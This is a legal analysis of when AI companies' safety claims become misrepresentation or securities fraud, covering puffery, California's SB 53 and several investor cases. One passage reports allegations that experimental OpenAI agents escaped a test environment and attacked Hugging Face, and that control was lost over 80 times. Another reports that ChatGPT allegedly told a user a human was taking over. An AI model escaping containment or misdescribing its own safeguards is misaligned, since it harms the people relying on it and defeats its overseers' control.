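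The same reasoning could cover a chatbot that misdescribes its own safeguards. The family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan who died by suicide in July 2025, alleges that ChatGPT told him a human was taking over the conversation when it had no such feature. Someone who believes this may wait for help that isn't coming. A deployer with an accurate safety page can still face such a claim, so it should test what its chatbot says about the filter as well as the filter itself.

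### Which safety statements carry the most risk?

A safety statement is riskier the more precisely someone can check it. The table lists kinds of statements from the least risky to what is probably the riskiest.

| Kind of statement | Invented example | How a plaintiff would attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Slogan | "Safety is at the heart of our chatbot" | Show that in context it implied a specific fact |
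| Promise to act | "We ban users who threaten others" | Show that the company did not do so, or never meant to |
| Measured rate | "Misses fewer than 1% of dangerous messages" | Ask for the test behind the number |
| Description of a setting | "Blocks self-harm content at medium severity and above" | Compare it with the configuration log |

### Slogans

Courts dismiss claims based on puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. According to News From The States, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins with a slogan from ChatGPT's parental-controls page, "Built with safety in mind", followed by "Not so." On its own, the slogan is probably puffery, because a company can build something with safety in mind and still build it badly. Florida's better argument is that parents read the slogan next to a description of controls for their children and took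 it to mean that the controls worked.

Comparative safety claims are riskier. Uber advertised "the safest ride on the road", and taxi companies sued it for false advertising. In *L.A. Taxi Cooperative v. Uber* (2015), a federal judge refused to dismiss the claim because a reasonable customer could take those words to mean that Uber was measurably safer than a taxi. Prosecutors in San Francisco and Los Angeles also sued over Uber's safety advertising, saying its background checks, which did not use fingerprints, had missed drivers with criminal records. Uber agreed in 2016 to pay at least $10 million.

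A background check is a filter, and Uber got into legal trouble for praising one that was less strict than an available alternative. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's phrase "industry-leading" is easier to test than the slogan Florida chose, because an expert could compare ChatGPT's protections for teenagers with those of its competitors.

### Promises to act

YOLO was an app that let teenagers send anonymous messages through Snapchat. It told users that it would ban them for inappropriate use and reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages. Carson Bride, a 16-year-old in Oregon, received abusive messages through the app and died by suicide in 2020. His estate and other users allege that YOLO never kept its promise and could not have, because it had no more than ten staff for millions of users.

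In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, ruling on a motion to dismiss, let the misrepresentation claims continue. It held that Section 230 did not bar them because they concerned YOLO's own promise rather than a general duty to moderate what users wrote. But it dismissed the claims that the app's anonymity was a defective design.

A California appeal court held in *Tarmann v. State Farm* (1991) that a broken promise is misrepresentation only if the speaker did not intend to keep it when making it. A company that sincerely planned to review every self-harm alert and later ran out of staff would have a defence to a false-promise claim. It would lose much of this protection if it wrote "we review every alert", because that statement describes what the company does now and can be misrepresentation even if the company was only careless about whether it was true.

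### Measured rates

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' conditions for medical staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is false content that a model invents. After an investigation, the Texas attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the software's safety.

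The parties settled in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing, maintained that its figure was accurate and paid no penalty. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises such a figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to support its claims. It must also warn customers about harmful uses of its products that it knows or reasonably should know about.

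A rate that low is very hard to demonstrate. A company that checked 300,000 summaries and found no severe hallucinations could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. If it checked only 3,000 and found none, it could claim with the same confidence only that the rate was below about 1 in 1,000. The figure also depends on who decides which errors are "severe", and on whether the company counts errors before or after a clinician corrects them.

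Texas could act without an injured patient because hospitals might rely on the company's stated error rate, which the company allegedly could not support. A deployer that publishes a miss rate for its filter would face the same questions, and misses are harder to count than errors in a summary.

### Descriptions of a setting

An accurate safety statement can become false when the company changes the settings it describes. Suppose a company writes that its filter blocks medium-severity content, and an engineer later raises the threshold to High to reduce complaints. The statement is now false for every customer who reads it, and the configuration log records the date of the change. The company can hardly call the statement an opinion. Under the older law of misrepresentation, a seller who learns that an earlier statement has become untrue must also correct it before a customer who is relying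 on it completes the deal.

A vendor's default settings can also make a deployer's safety statement misleading. For example, a deployer might state that it uses "Google's standard safety filters" and then move to a newer Gemini model, where the adjustable filters are off by default. The statement is still literally true, but parents would assume the filters are on.

In 2022, Google paid $391.5 million to settle with 40 states over its incomplete description of a setting. It had told users that it no longer stored the places they went when "Location History" was off, but a separate setting, on by default, continued to record their locations.

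California's suit against OpenAI also concerns safeguards that applied in one setting but not another. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An August letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it had run the test "without production classifiers used to prevent models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity".

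Turning off a filter to measure what a model can do is a normal part of testing. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes, did not follow its own policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

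The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The disclosure would be misleading if readers took 27 to be the complete count. OpenAI might answer that it had disclosed the serious incidents, in which case the exact wording of the disclosure will matter. California seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution, and any profits from the alleged violations.

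OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs' difficulties do not make OpenAI's assurances accurate, though his response may be a fair point about the technology.

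### California's SB 53

A company can usually avoid these claims by making no promises, but California now requires the largest developers to make some. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

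SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from these models or about how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but the exemption does not cover the separate duty to follow the framework. Only the state attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

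"Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A false claim about a self-harm filter would therefore normally fall outside SB 53, even if several users died in separate incidents, and plaintiffs would have to rely on the older laws.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as High. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards for models with this rating, to prevent them from acting contrary to their developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous but read it as requiring those safeguards only for models that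 could also work autonomously over long periods, which it believed this one could not.

The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no enforcement action over the coding model appears to have followed by early December 2026. The framework's ambiguous wording gives OpenAI a reasonable defence to a charge of making misleading statements, but a weaker one to a charge of not following the framework, since OpenAI wrote the text. But if courts always read frameworks against the developer, other companies may publish frameworks that commit them to very little.

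Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that in September the Midas Project also accused OpenAI of committing to publish risk assessments, including on loss of control, and then not doing so for its Astra models. If the commitment is clear, this accusation would be easier to prove, because it depends on whether OpenAI published the assessments. The title page of California's November complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that other laws forbid, so the attorney general may not have to choose between it and SB 53.

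### Is it safer to say less?

*Estate of Bride* suggests that a company can reduce its liability by making no safety promises. Section 230 barred the plaintiffs' claims about the app's design, and they would have had no misrepresentation claim if YOLO had moderated just as badly but promised nothing. This result is uncomfortable because it rewards a company for telling parents nothing.

A company that chooses to describe its product's safety can be liable for what it leaves out. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (California, 1997), school officials wrote glowing references for an administrator while allegedly knowing of complaints about his sexual misconduct. Another school hired him, and a student there said he molested her. The Supreme Court of California held that the officials could be liable for half-truths, statements that mislead because they omit a fact needed to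 make them accurate. Once they praised him, they could not safely leave out the complaints, though they could have declined to comment on his suitability or disclosed everything relevant. A company that advertises its self-harm filter without disclosing that the filter often fails in long conversations is in much the same position.

Courts are also less likely to excuse silence about a danger. In *Daugherty v. American Honda* (2006), a California appeal court held that Honda did not have to tell buyers about an engine defect that could cause oil leaks, partly because the buyers had not alleged any safety risk. A filter that fails to stop advice about suicide is a safety risk, so a company that knows about the failures would find it harder to make the same defence. Silence also does not help defeat a negligence claim, and may strengthen a failure-to-warn claim.

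Hospitals and schools will ask a vendor how well its filter works. The safest answer is usually a narrow one that gives the date, the setting and the test, such as "In March 2026, at the Medium setting, our filter caught 81% of the dangerous messages in a test of 5,000 single messages in English." This is weak advertising, but if the test was sound, the statement will still be true after the setting changes, and a customer can see what the test did not cover.

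## When do safety claims to investors become securities fraud?

A company that tells hospitals how well its filter works may tell investors the same thing. If the statement is false and the share price falls because the truth comes out, investors can sue, even though the filter never harmed them. Most such suits rely on Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The rule forbids untrue statements of material fact and half-truths in connection with buying or selling securities.

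A hypothetical publicly traded company runs a companion chatbot. In its annual report in February, it tells investors, "Our self-harm filters are always on." In May, after complaints about false alarms, it raises the blocking threshold from medium to high severity. The chief executive repeats the sentence to investors in August. In November, a newspaper reports the change, along with the death of a user whose messages the old setting would have blocked. The company's shares fall 15% that day.

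### False statements, half-truths and silence

A statement must be false or misleading when the company makes it. The February report was accurate, so the investors' case depends mainly on what the chief executive said in August. That statement would have been false if the company had switched the filter off for some users, but the company can reply that the filter was on and merely blocked less. The investors would then have to argue that "always on" was a half-truth, because a reasonable investor would take it to mean that the company had not weakened the protection. That reading is plausible, but a court would also consider the company's other documents. If its safety page said that it often adjusts its thresholds, the investors might well lose on this point.

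The claim would fail if the company had never mentioned its filters. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), a Macquarie subsidiary stored a high-sulphur fuel oil that an upcoming international rule would largely drive out of shipping. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public filings, and its shares fell about 41% in 2018 after it announced a drop in its storage business. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that this part of Rule 10b-5 does not cover pure silence, even when another SEC rule requires a company to disclose the information. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. The invented company is closer to the second child, who told a half-truth.

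### Materiality, scienter, reliance and loss

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the total mix of available information. Puffery such as "We care deeply about safety" fails this test because it gives an investor almost no information. The state of the self-harm filter probably matters to the value of a company whose only product is a companion chatbot, but it would matter much less at a company that earns nearly all its money from spreadsheet software.

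Scienter is usually the hardest element to prove. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, the complaint must state facts that support a strong inference of intent to deceive or severe recklessness, and that inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. The Act also generally postpones discovery until the judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss, so investors must find evidence of what executives knew without being able to demand the company's documents. They usually get it from former employees, leaks and government investigations.

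In the invented case, if a product manager changed the threshold and the chief executive repeated an old sentence without checking it, the chief executive was careless but probably did not commit fraud. If the chief executive had approved the change in May, or received a monthly report that showed the new threshold, the fraud claim would have a good chance of surviving.

Investors in a listed company can prove reliance more easily. Courts presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects the company's public statements, so investors need not have read the statement. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement had no effect on the price.

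Finally, investors must prove loss causation, meaning that the share price fell because the truth came out. The newspaper reported the death and the new threshold together, and some of the 15% fall may reflect fear of a lawsuit over the death, which investors might have felt whatever the company had said about its filters. An expert would have to separate the effects of the two on the price. If a technology site had reported the new threshold in June and the price had not moved, the claim would probably fail, because the information was already public before the price fell.

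### Forecasts and opinions

The 1995 Act also has a safe harbour for forecasts. In a private suit, a company is not liable for a forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and added meaningful warnings, or if the investors cannot show that the speaker actually knew it was false. "We plan to keep our filters on" might qualify, but "our filters are always on" does not, because it describes the present.

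Opinions also get some protection. In a 2025 case against the software company GitLab, a judge dismissed claims about its AI features partly because the company had used phrases such as "we believe", according to *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026). But an opinion can still mislead if the speaker does not hold it, or if it implies a basis that does not exist. A company that had never tested its filters would therefore risk misleading investors by saying "we believe our filters are effective".

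### Four cases about safety and testing

Courts have recently considered investor suits over Cruise's robotaxis (*In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, Eastern District of Michigan, 2025, published by FindLaw), Tesla's driver assistance (*Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc*, Ninth Circuit, 2025, on appeal from *Lamontagne v. Tesla*), CrowdStrike's security software (*In re CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. Securities Litigation*, Western District of Texas, 2026) and Boeing's 737 MAX (*College Retirement Equities Fund v. Boeing*, Northern District of Illinois, 2026, summarised by Mondaq). All four decisions concern motions to dismiss, so no court has found that any of these companies committed fraud.

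| Statement | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise: "the human out of the loop" | Dismissed | Plausibly false, but little sign that the speaker knew |
| Cruise: "fully driverless" | Dismissed | Cruise and its parent had explained that this meant no driver in the car |
| Cruise: "Level 4" autonomy | Survived against Cruise and two executives | Cars allegedly failed a published definition, and the two received detailed reports |
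| Tesla: "capable of zero intervention drives" | Dismissed | It did not claim that the cars never needed a driver |
| CrowdStrike: "we always do canary deployments" | Dismissed | It came from an obscure blog post that the annual reports contradicted |
| CrowdStrike: meets federal security requirements | Dismissed | Plausibly false, but no strong sign of scienter |
| Boeing: existing procedures were adequate for crews | Survived against Boeing and its chief executive | He had allegedly been briefed on the danger |
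| Boeing: new safety processes were in place | Dismissed | Plausibly false, but no strong sign of scienter |

In October 2021, Dan Ammann, chief executive of the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, told investors that Cruise's cars could operate without a human in the loop. But Cruise employed remote operators, who allegedly helped the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Judge Shalina Kumar held that a reasonable investor could take Ammann's words to mean no human input at all. However, the complaint did not connect him to any data about the remote operators, so the claim failed on scienter. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) describes only the first part of this ruling, which could leave readers thinking that the claim survived.

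On an engineering society's scale of automation, a "Level 4" car must do all the driving within its intended conditions and bring itself to a safe stop when it cannot continue. According to the complaint, Cruise's cars regularly got stranded in traffic, and remote operators directed them 2–4% of the time. Kyle Vogt, who succeeded Ammann, allegedly received monthly figures on remote assistance and calls about broken-down cars almost every night. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, sat on Cruise's board and heard general updates, but the judge would not infer from this that she had seen the damaging data.

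Judge Kumar went through the definition of "Level 4" in detail and found alleged facts that conflicted with it, whereas "fully driverless" had only the meaning that GM and Cruise had given it. Pao and colleagues, who expect companies to turn to vaguer language, think the "Level 4" claims survived because judges lack the expertise to evaluate technical terms, but the opinion doesn't read that way. Like "Level 4", a company's statement that its filter "blocks self-harm content at medium severity and above" gives investors something they can check. "Always on" is more like "fully driverless", and its meaning may depend on how the company has used it elsewhere.

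Barra had also called Cruise's cars safer than a human driver. The judge dismissed the investors' challenge to that statement because the complaint described many of the cars' mistakes but gave no comparable figures for human drivers. Investors challenging a claim that a filter "outperforms human moderators" would need error rates for both.

The most damaging allegations concerned a crash in October 2023. A Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise gave reporters a video that ended before the dragging. Vogt allegedly knew about the dragging and had insisted on approving every video and statement, so the judge let this claim continue against him and Cruise. In February 2026, she dismissed all the remaining claims against GM and its executives, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal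 of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers at Paul, Weiss. The case against the Cruise defendants continues, and Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al* reports that the investors asked in late May for permission to sue as a class.

Tesla's investors sued over statements made from 2019 to 2023. The Ninth Circuit read Elon Musk's safety claims as comparing drivers who used Tesla's driving technology with drivers who did not, because Tesla also said that the technology needed a fully attentive driver. Tesla's repeated warnings that the work was complex and might run late also weakened the inference of fraud. The investors pointed out that Musk was closely involved in the engineering, but they could not connect his involvement to any specific information that contradicted him.

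Jacobsen and Liu (2026), in *The rise of 'AI-washing' claims in securities class actions*, report that the trial judge treated "superhuman" as puffery but thought Musk's statements about safety statistics were definite enough to sue over. The Ninth Circuit still found that the investors had not adequately alleged that any safety statement was false. Its ruling is unpublished and sets no precedent. The court refused to rehear the case in January 2026 (Mealey's, 2026, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*). Tesla has since asked a court to dismiss a newer investor suit, which it says makes nearly identical allegations (Ruscoe, 2026, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*). The August 2025 jury verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash does not conflict with the Ninth Circuit's ruling, because a product can be defective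 without the company having lied to its investors.

The CrowdStrike case is the most useful one for a company that advertises its testing. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and the company's shares fell nearly 32% in eleven days. CrowdStrike had sent the update to every customer at once. Trying it on a few customers first, called a canary deployment, would probably have limited the damage. Judge Robert Pitman nevertheless found that 13 of the 15 challenged statements were not actionable. In one of them, the chief executive had said, "We test more than anyone else", but the transcript and the slide on screen showed that he meant tests of how well the software stopped attackers.

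The canary statement appeared in an engineer's technical post about data formats. Judge Pitman thought it implausible that an investor would rely on it over annual reports that described instant protection for all customers. A customer who chose the product because of that post might have a better claim under consumer law, where the usual test is whether the statement misled the people it reached.

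The two claims about federal requirements failed on scienter. A former employee had sent the executives a video about understaffing, but it did not mention update testing. The investors also did not allege that the executives sold shares while the price was high. The investors chose not to amend their complaint, and the case is over, according to Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check's *CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. (NASDAQ: CRWD) Securities Fraud Class Action*.

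Boeing's investors revived some of their claims by amending their complaint. Judge Manish Shah had at first dismissed the claims about flight crew procedures because the complaint did not show what the chief executive knew. The amended complaint alleged that the chief executive had helped prepare a bulletin identifying the software malfunction as a safety issue. But Judge Shah dismissed all the claims based on 251 further statements connected with a door plug that blew off a plane in 2024. Some statements were too vague, and the safe harbour covered others, such as commitments to invest in safety. He refused to let the investors amend these claims again. Because part of the case continues, an appeal would normally have to wait for a final judgment.

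### Evolv's investors

An investor sued Evolv, which makes weapons scanners, in March 2024, alleging that the company had overstated how well its scanners detected knives and guns. The complaint followed critical press reports and the company's announcements of FTC and SEC inquiries, according to The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability. A later version of the complaint also relied on differences between the public and private reports of an outside test, according to *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), a study by the consulting firm Charles River Associates.

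In October 2024, Evolv announced that some of its sales had involved side terms that its accountants did not know about, and that investors should not rely on about two years of its financial statements. The shares fell by about 40% in a day, and fell again the following week when the company dismissed its chief executive. Investors added to their case an accusation that Evolv had improperly recorded millions of dollars in revenue from unpaid trials, according to Law360's *In re Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc. Securities Litigation*.

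Evolv agreed to pay $15 million to settle, and the investors asked a judge for preliminary approval in April 2026. They said the settlement was about 9% of the maximum damages they could hope to prove, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026), which implies a maximum of roughly $167 million. They also said the settlement was more than twice the median recovery in similar cases in 2025.

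It is hard to say how much of the $15 million was for the claims about detection. The largest fall in Evolv's share price followed the accounting news. The press had reported since November 2022 that the scanners had trouble detecting knives, so Evolv could argue that investors knew about the scanners' limits long before the later falls. Shareholders may therefore have a weak case over a misleading claim about a scanner's sensitivity, even when a regulator has a strong one.

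### How many suits are there?

Consultants count AI-related investor suits in different ways. CRA searched court dockets for words such as "machine learning" and read the complaints. In *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, a report by the consulting firm Secretariat, Shah, Riper and Nasta started with a Stanford list, removed suits without specific allegations about AI, and added others from the second half of 2025.

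| | CRA | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to March 2026 | 2020 to 2025 |
| Suits | 87 | 51 |
| Filed in 2024 | 23 | Fewer than in 2025 |
| Filed in 2025 | 21 | 16, a record |
| Suits alleging exaggerated AI abilities | 37 | 33 |
| Other main allegations | Demand for AI products (67), limits or failures (25), risk disclosures (24) | Undisclosed risks or limits (18), failures of the AI itself (6) |

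A suit can fall into several categories. CRA's total is larger mainly because it includes suits about customer demand for a company's AI products, which is unrelated to safety. Neither study counts safety claims separately. The closest figure is the six suits over failures of the AI itself, including those against Evolv and Tesla.

Investors have had difficulty winning these cases. Law360's article covers nine rulings on motions to dismiss in suits filed between January 2023 and June 2025, and in all nine the judge dismissed at least some claims. Shah and colleagues found eight settlements with a median of about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for investor class actions generally, though eight settlements are too few to support much of a conclusion.

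### The SEC's cases

The SEC brought its first cases over false AI claims in March 2024, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said that its AI used clients' data to choose investments, but it had no such system. The firms paid a total of $400,000 without admitting fault. In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which had said that its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders. The SEC found that the great majority of orders needed human help.

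These cases concerned whether the AI existed and who did the work. As of early December 2026, the SEC does not appear to have brought a case over the strictness of an AI company's safety filters. It may bring one, since Pao and colleagues report that its examiners made companies' claims about AI a priority for 2026.

The closest SEC case about safety is probably its 2022 settlement with Boeing. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing assured the public that the plane was safe, although an internal review had found a safety problem with its automated flight-control software. Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive paid $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

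The SEC charged only negligence, which is enough under parts of the Securities Act of 1933 that cover the offer or sale of securities. Private investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5 for negligence alone. If the invented company had been selling shares in August, the SEC might have had a case against its chief executive just for failing to check whether the sentence was still true.

### Selling shares to the public

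A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that investors receive. Section 11 of the 1933 Act makes the company liable if the registration statement, when it takes effect, contains an untrue statement of material fact or a misleading half-truth. Investors need not prove scienter and usually need not prove reliance. They must show that their shares were issued under that registration statement, and the company can reduce the damages by proving that something other than the misstatement caused the price to fall.

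Section 11 also applies when a company says nothing about a material fact that the SEC's rules required it to include, a difference from Rule 10b-5 that the Supreme Court noted in *Macquarie*. The SEC's disclosure rules require a company to describe the main risks of the investment and any known uncertainty that is reasonably likely to affect its results materially, though they do not mention filters or thresholds.

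Suppose the invented company were going public and had loosened its filter two months before the prospectus took effect. Investors would still have to show that "always on" was misleading and material, but it would not matter whether anyone senior knew about the change. The safe harbour for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. The company would not have to publish its exact thresholds, and doing so might help people evade the filter. But it should say that it adjusts them and disclose any change large enough to affect lawsuits, regulation or the number of users.

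A prospectus can also mislead by presenting a known problem as a mere possibility. In a 2021 case against Google's parent, Alphabet, the Ninth Circuit let investors sue over a report that described privacy failures as a risk when the company allegedly already knew about one. An AI company's statement that "our safeguards may fail in long conversations" could be misleading in the same way if the company's own tests show that they often do.

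This may soon matter a great deal because AI developers may go public. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft registration statement in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, might each list during the year at more than $1 trillion. Anthropic had made no public filing as of September 6, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

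The State of AI, a news site, argues that Anthropic has for years been able to warn about the dangers of AI at little risk to itself, whereas warnings in a prospectus carry legal liability. Reassurances seem to carry more legal risk than warnings. Frank warnings usually help a company, as they helped Tesla, provided that they don't present events that have already happened as hypothetical. A developer that has described its safeguards in system cards and published safety frameworks will have to make sure that its prospectus matches those documents and the settings it actually runs.

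About a quarter of the suits in CRA's study include a Section 11 claim, a higher share than among investor class actions generally. The examples CRA describes mostly concern customers and demand. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have sued a leading AI developer for misdescribing its safeguards in a prospectus. Developers can face investor claims even before they go public, because Rule 10b-5 also covers private share sales. A venture fund that bought shares privately would usually have to prove that it actually relied on the false statement, because those shares have no public market price.

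### Does every accident become fraud?

Shah and colleagues call the suits against Tesla and GM "effectively AI product liability repackaged as securities fraud". Many critics of investor suits similarly object that lawyers can present almost any accident as a fraud on investors, because nearly every company says it takes safety seriously and a bad accident usually lowers the share price. The people who were hurt get nothing from such a suit. If the company pays, its current shareholders bear the cost of compensating people who bought shares earlier.

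An accident may reveal that a safety claim contradicted information an executive had, but it does not create the contradiction. CrowdStrike's outage stopped flights and disrupted hospitals, and the company's executives admitted that they had got things "horribly wrong", but investors recovered nothing. Judge Pitman wrote that a decision about testing that looks bad in hindsight is not securities fraud. The claims that survived against Cruise and Boeing combined a specific statement with allegations that a named executive had information contradicting it.

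The objection is stronger when it is about the cost of litigation. Even a weak case is expensive to defend, so a company may settle. It may also respond by telling investors less about its safeguards, which would make it harder for them to favour careful companies.

The scienter requirement can also discourage executives from learning about their company's safety settings. Vogt stayed in the Cruise case largely because he allegedly read the safety reports, while the claims about "Level 4" failed against Barra because the complaint did not show that she had seen the same data. Not asking about a threshold is still a poor strategy, because courts can treat a refusal to investigate obvious warning signs as reckless. It is even worse before a share offering. Directors and the officers who sign a registration statement can defend themselves under Section 11 by proving that they made a reasonable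 investigation, which an executive who asked no questions cannot do.
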